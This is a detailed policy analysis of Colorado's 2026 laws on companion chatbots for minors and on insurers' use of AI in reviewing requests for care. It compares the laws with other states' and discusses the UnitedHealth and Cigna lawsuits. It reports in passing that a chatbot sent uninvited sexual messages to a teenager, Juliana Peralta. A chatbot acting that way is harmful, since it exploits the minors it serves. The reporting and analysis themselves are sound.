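A smaller edit could matter more. The House's text required operators to take reasonable measures to prevent, among other things, statements simulating "a romantic or sexual innuendo". The committee replaced the reference to innuendo with "companionship". If this means romantic companionship, the rule covers bots that play a boyfriend or girlfriend. If it means any companionship, the rule could cover any bot that presents itself as a child's friend, as many companion apps do. The words that the amendment strikes don't exactly match the House's text, so the amendment alone doesn't show which meaning legislators intended.

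On the Senate floor, senators passed an amendment to toughen the rules on sexual content. It came from Senator Kyle Mullica, who represents the district where Juliana Peralta's mother lives. The Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the amendment required a chatbot to shut down any conversation that turned sexual, even if the chatbot brought up the subject unprompted.

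The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted law describes a narrower duty to stop, which arises only from a user's prompt. If the summary is accurate, that duty wouldn't have covered the uninvited sexual messages that NPR reported in Juliana's case. When a bot starts the sexual conversation, only the duty to take technically feasible measures would apply.

Mullica told the Miami Herald that he had also voted for an amendment to address the "technically feasible" language, but it failed. It was probably L.025, the only Senate floor amendment that the legislature's record marks as lost.

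| Provision | Introduced in February | After the House | After the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content and minors | Reasonable measures | Technically feasible measures | Technically feasible measures, plus a protocol to stop engaging |
| Emotional dependence in minors | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures, extended to isolation from other people | Reasonable measures, with companionship added to the list |
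| Users' ages | No duty to estimate | Duty to estimate or obtain | Duty to estimate, and an estimate counts as knowledge |
| Chat features inside other software | Exempt | No exemption | Exempt unless built for companionship or part of social media |
| Voice assistants and self-harm | Exempt regardless of content | Exempt only if unable to "maintain" dialogue about it | Exempt only if unable to "encourage" dialogue about it |

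### Why critics called the law meaningless

Senator Dylan Roberts, a Democrat, argued that companies would decide for themselves what was technically feasible, because neither the bill nor any other Colorado statute defined the term. According to The Gazette, he told the Senate that this would give them "immunity" and that amendments removing parts of the bill had made it "meaningless". Senator Lisa Frizell, a Republican, objected to the idea behind the phrase, arguing that companies created this software and so must answer for what it does. If they can't control it, she said, "we have a much bigger problem".

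Cynthia Montoya, Juliana's mother, said in a statement before the final Senate vote that companies unable to stop their products from exploiting children should "keep them off the shelves". She thought even Mullica's amendment left wide loopholes, and she asked Polis to veto the bill.

Roberts overstated the legal effect. Statutes often require "reasonable" conduct without defining it, and courts, not companies, decide what such undefined terms mean. The official summary of the enacted law mentions no immunity from other lawsuits, so families can still sue for negligence. A company might cite its compliance with the law in its defence, but a court wouldn't have to treat that as decisive.

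The critics have a stronger point about enforcement. A company knows far more about its own system than the attorney general does. If it says that a better filter would not work, the state needs experts and access to the system to show otherwise, yet the final fiscal note includes no new money for the Department of Law. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, raised the same concern about several states' bills in Transformer's March news report *Six states, one playbook*. He said that leaving enforcement to an attorney general can be a problem when the office lacks staff. He still testified for Colorado's bill later that month, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the House hearing.

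Parents also objected to how legislators wrote the bill. Senator Byron Pelton, a Republican, read out a letter in which Annalee Schott's parents, Lori and Avery, complained that "Colorado grieving families were left outside the door" while technology companies had a seat inside.

Bereaved parents, including Montoya and Lori Schott, spoke at the hearings. The Colorado General Assembly's record of the Senate hearing also lists the National Parents Union and Mothers Against Media Addiction among the opponents. But the parents complained about the drafting, which happened before and between the hearings. Neither hearing's record lists a speaker for Google, OpenAI, Meta or Character.AI, so any influence those companies had on the bill came by other means.

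Other groups that work with children were divided. The Colorado PTA supported the bill at both hearings, while Children's Hospital Colorado asked senators to amend it. The Colorado Alliance of Boys & Girls Clubs asked for changes in March and supported the bill in May, after the House strengthened it.

### What part did Google play?

NPR reported in September that Google was helping to draft chatbot laws around the country. Wilson cited that investigation in October and said Google had helped shape Colorado's bill.

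In March, Transformer compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho and found that all six resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also limited who could sue, and their wording might let a company avoid the rules on children if it suspected, but had not been told, that a user was a minor. Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii.

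Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the tech industry, described a familiar strategy in which lobbyists supply whole bills and use other groups to create the appearance of local support.

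Similar wording is weak evidence of authorship, because legislators routinely copy bills from other states. But if Google did supply a template, the later changes in Colorado show that legislators accepted some of it and changed a good deal. The House removed the exemption for chatbots inside other software, and the Senate restored it only with conditions. Legislators also tightened the rules on users' ages, although Bagchi's group had attacked such rules in Hawaii for pushing companies toward invasive checks. They kept enforcement with public officials.

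Healthier Colorado led the campaign for the bill. Its communications director, Mary Kate Morr, told Wilson that the group had consulted technology companies along with mental health providers and teenagers, and had "pushed for even more than was ultimately signed".

### The case for passing it

Healthier Colorado, which supported the bill, argued when Polis signed it that "technically feasible" refers only to whether a technology can do something, "without factoring in economic or operational considerations", and doesn't let companies decide what they can manage. On this reading, the April amendment made the bill stricter by removing the objection that a safeguard costs too much, which a company could raise against a requirement to take "reasonable" measures. A company could now object only that the safeguard doesn't work.

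Suppose a second AI system could check every reply to a minor and block nearly all sexual content, but would double the cost of running the chatbot. Under a reasonableness standard, a small operator might persuade a court that this was too expensive. On Healthier Colorado's reading, the operator would have to add the system or stop offering the chatbot to minors.

Senator Matt Ball, a Democrat who supported the bill, conceded that it wasn't perfect but said it was far better than existing law, which had nothing on chatbots. The sponsors promised to return to the subject. Iman Jodeh called the law a "first step" on the day Polis signed it, the Miami Herald reported. In Healthier Colorado's May release, Colette Simkins, an educator who testified for the bill, compared it to how schools act at once on a serious problem and adjust later.

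Ball's argument was strong by May 8, when only five days of the session were left and a fight over the central standard could have killed the bill. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the whole process, because Connecticut passed a stricter law the same year. But Polis might not have signed a stricter bill. In 2025 he vetoed one that would have required social media companies to remove certain accounts, citing privacy and innovation.

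### What does "technically feasible" mean?

Healthier Colorado says technical feasibility is "used across Colorado law". According to Wilson, the bill's sponsors said their language mirrored duties the state already places on landlords and companies that hold consumer data.

The Colorado Privacy Act of 2021 is an example of the second kind. It requires companies to give people who request their personal data a copy in a readily usable format "to the extent technically feasible". As Healthier Colorado argues, the phrase there concerns what a system can do. But it also limits the company's duty, and the company makes the first judgment about where that limit lies, which is what Roberts feared. The comparison is imperfect because a company either can or can't export a file in a given format, whereas a filter for sexual content may catch 95% of it, and the chatbot law doesn't specify whether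 that is enough.

Colorado's oil and gas law offers better support for the claim about cost. Until 2019, it required regulators to consider "cost-effectiveness and technical feasibility" when they limited environmental damage. If technical feasibility already included cost, legislators would have had no reason to list cost-effectiveness separately. The Colorado Supreme Court applied that provision in *Colorado Oil and Gas Conservation Commission v. Martinez* (2019) but didn't need to define the phrase.

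A federal decision supports the same reading. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that "feasible" in a workplace safety law meant "capable of being done", and that regulators did not have to weigh costs against benefits. Colorado's courts don't have to interpret a different statute the same way, but Healthier Colorado still has the stronger argument about cost.

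It also says that operators must "exhaust every effort available", but the Colorado House text requires "technically feasible measures", not *all* such measures. A company with a weak filter could argue that the filter is a technically feasible measure. A court might reject this argument because the law requires measures "to prevent" sexual content, and a filter that rarely works prevents little of it. Requiring "all technically feasible measures" would have avoided the argument.

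This reading may also be stricter than its supporters intend. Refusing to hold open-ended conversations with minors is technically feasible, as Character.AI showed in 2025. If cost and business needs are irrelevant, any company that can't otherwise keep its bot from producing sexual content for minors might have to stop holding those conversations too. That is close to Montoya's demand to take unsafe products off the shelves.

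The attorney general's August draft falls between these positions. It would compare an operator's safeguards with those that other companies already use, so the operator couldn't rely on its own opinion of what is possible. ChatGPT's version for teenagers already blocks sexual role play, so a large rival would find it hard to argue that such a block is infeasible. The test would be less demanding where the whole industry has the same weakness, such as safeguards that fail in long conversations.

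### Is it the strongest law in the country?

Healthier Colorado called the law the strongest of its kind in the country in the headline of its signing-day release, but "one of the strongest" in the text. The second claim is easier to defend, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), and Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September.

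| State | Which chatbots | Notable duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Most public chatbots that simulate conversation | Estimate users' ages; escalate repeated or severe crises | Public officials; up to $20,000 per violation |
| California | Humanlike bots that sustain a relationship | Extra protection for known minors | Private suits; damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
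| New York | Humanlike bots that sustain a relationship | AI notice and crisis protocol, with no extra duties to minors | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington | Humanlike bots that sustain a relationship | No bot may claim to be human to any user; hourly notices to minors | Attorney general and private suits |
| Oregon | Humanlike bots that sustain a relationship | Further clinical intervention if a user remains suicidal after a referral | Private suits |

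Colorado's law has the broadest coverage of the five. Its definition clearly includes a general assistant that a teenager uses for homework one day and confides in the next. Under the other four states' laws, the assistant's maker could argue that it isn't covered because it doesn't sustain a relationship. None of those four states requires companies to estimate users' ages. Colorado also forbids false claims about more professions, including lawyers and dietitians.

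Some other states impose stricter duties. Washington's law requires hourly reminders for minors, according to a table by Student Privacy Compass (2026), while Colorado requires them every three hours from operators that choose repeated notices. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that New York also uses a three-hour interval. The value of more frequent reminders is uncertain, so Washington's shorter interval may not protect anyone. Oregon's rule on suicidal users looks more useful. It requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot should do when someone keeps talking about suicide after receiving a hotline number. Colorado requires an escalation procedure but doesn't specify what it must include.

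The largest gap is that Colorado families probably can't sue under the state's chatbot law, while families in California, Washington and Oregon can sue under theirs. Colorado's penalty of up to $20,000 is much larger than California's $1,000 in minimum damages, but it applies only if a public official brings a case. A private suit can go ahead even when the attorney general has other priorities. Industry groups argue that allowing private suits encourages frivolous claims, which is a real risk when a law offers fixed damages for a missing notice.

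Connecticut, which this comparison doesn't cover, has the strongest case for having a stricter rule for children. Its law bars a company from offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues. Even a company that has tried every available filter must keep the bot away from minors until the harm is no longer reasonably foreseeable. Colorado's critics wanted a rule of this kind, and because Connecticut has one, it is hard to accept that Colorado's law is "the strongest in the country".

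### The campaign for a stronger law in 2027

On October 13, parents from Blue Rising, an advocacy group that had opposed HB26-1263 in both chambers, called on legislators to strengthen it the following year. Lori Schott described "technically feasible" as "two words that gave Big Tech a get-out-of-jail card". She spoke of coming legislation to change the law's language, possibly along with other bills on harmful content. Montoya asked for a "robust, common-sense framework" that could change with the technology. The group also wants legislators to bring back the social media bill that Polis vetoed in 2025.

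Changing those two words would not resolve all of these objections. Montoya and Blue Rising testified against the bill in March, when it still required "reasonable" measures, and parents now criticise both phrases. A rule like Connecticut's or a private right to sue would come closer to what they want, though industry would probably resist the right to sue most strongly.

Attorney General Phil Weiser, then the Democratic candidate for governor, stood with the parents at the October event. Speaking about young people who feel disconnected and lonely, he said "we've got to do something about it", but he did not commit to a specific change in the chatbot law. The parents had reason to hope for his support because he had worked on a $17 billion settlement between Meta and a group of states. Polls at the time gave the Democrats a 12-point lead in the November election to replace Polis.

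The bill's original backers may be willing to help revise the law. The sponsors said during the session that they would work on the disputed language in later years, and Morr said Healthier Colorado intends "to continue building" on the law. Legislators will also have the attorney general's final rules. If those rules require companies to match the best safeguards already in use, the dispute over "technically feasible" may matter less in 2027 than the lack of private lawsuits.

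## What must health insurers do when AI reviews a request for care?

The House narrowed HB26-1139, the health insurance bill, in March, and several published summaries still describe duties that it removed.

The law regulates utilization review, the insurer's check on requested care. This check is called prior authorization when the insurer must finish it before the patient gets the care. Medical necessity is a judgment about whether the care suits a particular patient's condition under accepted medical standards. For example, an insurer whose plan covers hospital stays may still refuse to pay for one because it thinks the patient could recover safely at home.

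Insurers can use software at almost every step of reviewing a request for care. It can spot missing documents, pull facts from a medical record, compare them with the insurer's written criteria, predict how many days a patient will need in hospital, and recommend a decision. Colorado's law doesn't ban any of these uses, but it regulates the information used to make the recommendation, the records that companies keep, and how insurers issue some denials.

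### Which companies and which data?

As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) applies to carriers that use AI for utilization review, either directly or through someone else. It also applies to the private review companies that carriers hire and to pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug coverage for insurers. The same duties apply to Medicaid's managed care entities and to the organisations that run provider networks for the state's Behavioral Health Administration, but only when they review mental or behavioural health care. A hospital that uses AI to write its requests has no duties under these rules.

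A covered company must ensure that its AI system bases determinations on the patient's medical history, the circumstances her doctor describes and other relevant facts in her record. The system may not rely solely on group data "without reference to the individual's data". A carrier can therefore use software trained on earlier patients' data, as long as the software also considers the current patient's data. The act doesn't specify how much weight her own record must have. A carrier might argue that a brief check of each record is enough, even if group averages determine nearly every decision.

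The system must produce and keep documentation, audit logs and "model-governance records", which would normally show who approved the system, how it was tested and what changed later. The company must also review the system's performance periodically. But the act sets no interval for these reviews, no minimum accuracy and no period for keeping the logs, and it doesn't require an outside auditor.

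Companies must give the responsible state agency a written description of:

- the review functions for which they will use AI
- the points in the process at which they use it
- the human oversight, including the reviewers' qualifications and whether a human must approve an adverse determination
- the way they maintain audit information

This shows the agency how a company's process is supposed to work, but not how often the software is wrong. The act also does not require a company to tell patients or doctors that AI was used in a decision.

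Colorado's broader AI law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), mostly doesn't fill that gap. It counts insurers that are subject to the state's older law on insurance algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. It also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, from most of its duties, although they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. So a patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for her care generally can't use the law's rights to an explanation and human reconsideration.

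### A request for a hospital stay

Suppose a 58-year-old woman needs a hip replacement in February 2027 and has a health plan that Colorado regulates. Many patients go home within a day of this operation, but her surgeon asks for two nights in hospital because she has heart failure and lives alone.

The carrier's software may check the request against the carrier's criteria and approve it within minutes. No human has to take part, since the act expressly allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals". An earlier law, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1149* (2024), makes the approval valid for at least a calendar year and generally stops the carrier from withdrawing it.

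If the software recommends refusing the stay, it must have taken account of her heart failure and the surgeon's reasons. The carrier must then have a licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional review the case. The reviewer must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, which might rule out a dermatologist. But the reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor, so a nurse with long experience of surgical recovery might qualify. The act also requires a review of the plan's coverage terms.

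The carrier can't issue the denial if the reviewer disagrees with the software. If the reviewer approves the denial, the carrier must notify the patient and her surgeon. Under the 2024 law, the notice must include alternatives that the plan would cover, which might be a single night in hospital followed by visits from a nurse. The patient can then appeal.

### Which denials need a human?

The rules on data, records and disclosure apply to every covered company, but the human-review rule applies only to "a carrier's denial of coverage". If a review company or pharmacy benefit manager refuses care on a carrier's behalf, that probably still counts as the carrier's denial. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a Medicaid managed care entity that isn't acting for a carrier.

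The disclosure rule supports this narrow reading. If the act always required a human to approve an adverse determination, legislators would have had little reason to make companies disclose whether a human must do so. The act's opening declaration does refer to prohibiting automated adverse determinations "without qualified human review", with no mention of carriers. A court can use a declaration to interpret an unclear provision but would be reluctant to use one to add a duty missing from the operative text.

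The gap is smaller in practice for Medicaid. Federal rules already require managed care plans to have a person with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny or reduce a service. The state's Medicaid department also told legislative analysts that the bill largely wrote its existing practices into law, according to the final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1139* (2026).

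The rule covers only denials based at least partly on medical necessity. Software alone can still reject a request because the plan excludes the treatment or the patient's coverage has ended. A carrier might argue that a denial based on AI output and some other automated check doesn't rest "solely" on the AI. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat the rule's purpose.

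Delays are not covered either, although several summaries say they are. The final fiscal note states that a "denial or delay" cannot rest solely on AI output. *Health Care and Insurance* (2026), Colorado Legislative Council Staff's overview of the session's major laws, repeats the phrase, as does *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026), which the law firm Snell & Wilmer sent to clients six days after Polis signed the bill. The error probably comes from the summary of the introduced bill, which the legislature reprinted at the front of later versions after members had changed the text. The legislature's summary of the enacted law correctly mentions only denials.

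The difference could matter to the woman who needs a new hip. A carrier has five business days to approve a non-urgent request, deny it or mark it incomplete. If software marks her request incomplete on the fifth day and her surgeon takes three business days to reply, the carrier has another five to decide. She could wait 13 business days without anyone at the carrier looking at her case.

HB24-1149 limits such delays. The carrier must identify the specific information it needs, in line with its published criteria, and a request counts as approved if the carrier misses its deadline. These limits don't apply to a plan run by Denver Health or to any health maintenance organisation that provides most professional care through a single medical group, a description that fits Kaiser Permanente, because the prior authorization statute exempts them. HB26-1139 has no such exemption.

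### What the House removed

The House Committee on Health and Human Services rewrote much of the bill on March 4 and advanced it by 8 votes to 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Report* (2026) lists the changes.

| Subject | Introduced bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that need review | Denials and delays | Denials |
| Kind of review | "Independent" | "Human" |
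| Technology | AI systems and algorithms, each with its own definition | AI systems, with a definition borrowed from another law |
| Discrimination | Specific bans on direct and indirect discrimination, plus a general one | A general ban on discrimination that violates other laws |
| Disclosures to agencies | How the company will use and oversee AI | The four items listed above |
| Therapists and therapy chatbots | Detailed duties | Only the ban on paying for AI-conducted therapy |

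Legislators deliberately removed the word "delays" from the bill in two stages. The committee struck it from the legislative declaration and the human-review rule but left it in one phrase about the reviewer's approval. The House then removed it from that phrase on March 13. A court would therefore find it very hard to interpret the law as covering delays. Two years earlier, in HB24-1149, the legislature had formally found that delays from prior authorization could lead to hospitalisation, disability or death.

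The change from "independent" to "human" review also favoured insurers. The introduced bill didn't define "independent", which might have required a reviewer from outside the company, or only one who reached a conclusion without deferring to the software. The enacted law lets a carrier's own employee approve a denial after seeing the AI's recommendation. Whether this protects patients depends on how carefully the employee examines the case.

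The cuts to the discrimination clauses probably had less effect. The introduced bill barred AI that resulted in "algorithmic discrimination", a concept from the 2024 AI law that legislators repealed two months later anyway. The bill also cited Colorado's existing law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. That law still applies, and HB26-1139 still requires records showing compliance with it.

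One of the committee's amendments made the bill stricter. The original disclosure rule was so vague that a company could have met it with a few general sentences, and the amendment replaced it with the specific list.

The committee also deleted several pages on mental health, including a ban on selling chatbot users' mental health data and a requirement to notify users every 30 minutes that a therapy chatbot isn't human. The two other AI bills covered some of the same subjects.

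### An old definition with a new meaning

The committee borrowed a definition that SB26-189 later replaced with a definition of automated decision-making technology. The National Law Review noted that SB26-189 avoids the term "artificial intelligence" altogether.

If courts apply the new definition to utilization review, it could widen the law in one respect. The technology need only use computation, so a simple program that rejects requests by fixed rules might qualify, even though most people wouldn't call it AI. The House had deleted the word "algorithm" from the bill, but the new definition could still cover many algorithms.

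SB26-189's definition could also narrow HB26-1139, because it excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A program that condenses a 200-page medical record for a nurse might therefore not be covered by HB26-1139's rules, including those on audits. Yet a summary that left out the patient's heart failure could lead the nurse to approve a wrongful denial. The exclusion would not cover a tool that also scored or recommended a decision.

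### Who enforces the law?

HB26-1139 sets no penalty, creates no right for patients to sue, and does not specifically instruct any agency to write rules. Because the utilization review rules are in the insurance code, the Division of Insurance can use its general powers to regulate and discipline carriers. Legislative analysts expected the division to issue rules on AI and review the disclosures within its existing budget. The Colorado Hospital Association's *AI in Health Care* (2026) advised hospitals in June to watch for those rules.

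The 2024 prior authorization law expressly lets the insurance commissioner penalise anyone who breaks it. That power doesn't automatically extend to HB26-1139, because legislators put it in a separate section of the code. The commissioner can probably still act under the code's general provisions, but a company facing a large fine would have more grounds to contest it.

Violations may be harder to detect than to punish. The disclosures describe a company's intended process, so the division would have to examine audit logs and individual files to learn whether reviewers actually approved each denial. HB24-1149 requires carriers to publish the number of requests they approve and deny, the reasons for denials and the results of appeals. A sudden rise in denials overturned on appeal would give the division a reason to investigate, but the figures don't separate decisions that involved AI from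 the rest.

A patient can appeal to the insurer and, in many cases, then to an independent outside reviewer. Colorado law also lets some patients sue an insurer that unreasonably delays or denies a benefit, for twice the benefit's value plus legal fees. A patient could cite a missing human review as evidence that the denial was unreasonable. Federal law generally blocks these lawsuits for people insured through a private employer.

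### What did Colorado already require?

Colorado already required human involvement in medical-necessity denials. The state's statute on benefit denials required insurers to notify patients in writing and a licensed physician familiar with Colorado's standards of care to sign written denials on medical grounds. Insurers also had to make a reasonable investigation "based upon all available information" before denying a claim, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 4-2-17*.

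HB26-1139 doesn't repeal the signature rule, so a carrier that relies on a nurse to review a denial would still need a physician's signature on the letter. The new law adds a duty to review the case and approve the denial. For carriers that already had competent doctors examine each denial, the rules on data, audits and disclosure will probably require more new work than the human-review rule.

Since 2021, Colorado law has prohibited insurers from unfairly discriminating, by race or disability for example, through algorithms and outside consumer data such as credit histories. The law covers utilization review as well as pricing. But it concerns unequal treatment of groups, and an algorithm could treat all groups equally while wrongly refusing care to many patients in each.

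### Whose health plans fall outside the law?

Many Coloradans belong to health plans that the state can't regulate, even though their insurance cards come from companies it does regulate. The largest group is in self-funded employer plans, in which the employer pays for workers' care itself instead of buying insurance. These employers often hire an insurer to process claims, so workers may not know which kind of plan they have.

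HB26-1139 can govern a policy that a private employer buys from a carrier, but not a plan that the employer funds itself. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that relate to private employers' benefit plans. It makes an exception for state insurance law, but a state may not treat a self-funded plan as an insurer. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction between insured and self-funded plans in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990).

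ERISA would probably keep HB26-1139 from applying to a carrier that reviews requests for a self-funded employer, although the law's literal text might seem to cover it because it is still a carrier using AI. In *PCMA v. Mulready* (2023), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Colorado's federal courts held that ERISA barred several Oklahoma rules on pharmacy benefit managers, even though Oklahoma was regulating the companies that administered the plans instead of the plans themselves.

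Courts are more likely to uphold the law for policies that employers buy. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that gave members of such plans an independent medical review of denials. Under *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), however, a patient with an employer plan can't use state law to seek damages for the harm that a denial caused, though she can sue for the benefit she was owed.

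Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people on Medicare, are also outside the law. Congress lets states regulate little more than these plans' licensing and financial solvency. Federal employees' plans and military coverage follow federal rules too.

Perhaps a quarter of Coloradans have the state-regulated private coverage to which the human-review rule clearly applies. Around half of the state's residents have employer coverage and about one in six has Medicare. Nationally, about two-thirds of workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, according to surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, and just over half of Medicare beneficiaries are in Medicare Advantage. If Colorado resembles the country, roughly a third of its residents are in self-funded plans and nearly a tenth are in Medicare Advantage. The estimate excludes both groups, along with people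 who have Medicaid, traditional Medicare or no insurance.

People not covered by HB26-1139 still have some federal protection. Medicare Advantage plans must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. Workers in self-funded plans have less protection, because federal rules require their plans to consult a qualified health professional when someone appeals a denial that involved medical judgment, but not before the first denial. Some may benefit from HB26-1139 anyway if carriers find it simpler to use one process for all customers.

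### How do other states compare?

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, shares much of HB26-1139's wording on patient data, group data and periodic reviews, but its central rule is stricter. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity, and only a competent physician or other licensed health professional may decide what is medically necessary. California also requires insurers to let the state inspect their AI tools.

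Seven states, including Colorado, passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026).

| State | In effect from | Main limit on AI | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | May not be the sole means to deny, delay or modify care | Only a licensed physician or health professional may deny care as unnecessary |
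| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | May not be the sole basis to deny, delay or downgrade a request | AI may do the initial review |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | May not make coverage decisions alone | Insurers must disclose when they use AI in a review |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | May not be the sole basis for a carrier's medical-necessity denial | Companies describe their systems to state agencies |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | May not be the sole basis for coverage decisions | Amends the state's law on private review companies |
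| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Reviewers of adverse decisions must use independent medical judgment | Insurers must tell the state, doctors and patients about AI use |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | May not lower a billing code without a person's review | Covers payment of claims, not requests for care |

Colorado's rules on data and records are relatively detailed, and its law covers other kinds of company besides carriers. Its human-review rule is narrower than those of Washington and Iowa, which both cover delays. Under the wording of those two states' rules, a carrier can't let software alone approve three days in hospital when the doctor asked for five. In Colorado, a patient would have to argue, probably correctly, that cutting two days was a partial denial.

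Utah kept two protections that Colorado's law lacks: independent judgment by the reviewer and notice to the patient. The notice matters because a patient who doesn't know that software recommended denying her request has little reason to ask whether a human really reviewed it.

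## Does a human reviewer protect patients from wrongful AI denials?

A reviewer can stop a wrongful denial only by examining the case closely enough to disagree with the software. HB26-1139 requires a qualified human to review and approve a carrier's medical-necessity denials. But in the two best-known disputes over insurers' software, the insurers say doctors were already doing this, while the patients suing them say the software made the decisions anyway.

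### Is AI denying care in Colorado?

The day after Polis signed the bill, Senator Lisa Cutter repeated her claim that AI was denying Coloradans life-saving care "without human oversight". The Colorado Senate Democrats' *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* names no patient or insurer and gives no figure. The supporters quoted in KUNC's *As generative AI alters Colorado's medical system, state lawmakers propose some guardrails* (2026), a report on the bill's committee hearing, gave none of these either. One of them, Blair Skinner of the Mental Health Advocacy Network of Colorado, argued that AI shouldn't deny treatment "without a trained clinician involved", but cited no case in which it had. The Colorado General Assembly was more cautious than Cutter in the act's opening declaration, where it warned of the risks of relying on AI without meaningful oversight but did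 not find that Colorado insurers had done so.

Cutter could still be right. Patients rarely learn what part software played in a denial, and carriers' published figures don't show it. But state law already required a physician to sign these denials, so a carrier that left humans out entirely would probably have been breaking the law before 2027. A doctor signing without examining the case is more plausible, and much harder to detect from outside.

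Regulators have measured how many insurers use AI, but that figure is of little use for judging what happens to patients. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, reported in 2025 that 84% of 93 health insurers surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning. That share covers uses such as fraud detection, so it isn't the share of insurers whose software recommends denials.

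The most detailed evidence is national. Much of it concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which Colorado's law doesn't reach.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man with a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan, went into the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. The plan later stopped covering his follow-up care and, despite appeals on his behalf, didn't pay for the care he received after that. UnitedHealth Group admits these facts in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) but denies wrongdoing. Lokken has since died, and his estate leads a lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleging that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care.

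The program is an older kind of predictive software, not a language model like the one behind ChatGPT. It compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long she will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much she will recover there and where she will go next. UnitedHealth began using it for its Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) sets out the company's defence. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) follow patients through their stays. They can approve more days but can't deny them. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still needs the facility, one of about 122 physicians decides, applying Medicare's criteria and "without relying on nH Predict".

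However, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's need for care, so the software can influence a denial without recommending one. If it predicts 14 days for a woman who will need 25, her coordinator may question the stay in the second week, and a physician may then have to judge a case that would otherwise have come up later or not at all. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to choose the dates, but their managers may have limited that freedom. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is about four hours for a predicted stay of 17 days. Even if the goal applied only to each employee's average, it would have given employees a reason to treat the prediction as a target.

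The lawsuit may show whether that happened. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made these recommendations, as well as records from its internal AI review board (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). But the company does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code, so the case could reveal a good deal about how employees used the predictions and much less about how accurate they were.

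The court dismissed most of the original claims, holding that federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action, which would let the named patients sue on behalf of others. They have until December 31 to request certification. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the Minnesota court expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

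### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is much simpler. It checks whether the diagnosis code on a bill is one Cigna's policy accepts for the procedure. This is closer to a fixed rule than to AI, and Cigna (2025) denies that it is even an "algorithm". Because PxDx checks requests for payment, a denial can leave a patient with a bill for care she has already had.

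ProPublica revealed the practice in March 2023, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Citing the article, patients who sued that July allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 requests would take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

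In a joint filing by lawyers for the two sides, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate (Danas and Tishyevich, 2025, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*). It says that it designed PxDx to speed up approvals, and that a doctor sees the procedure, the diagnosis and the relevant policy before signing off on a denial. The company has also said that only "a small subset of services" goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

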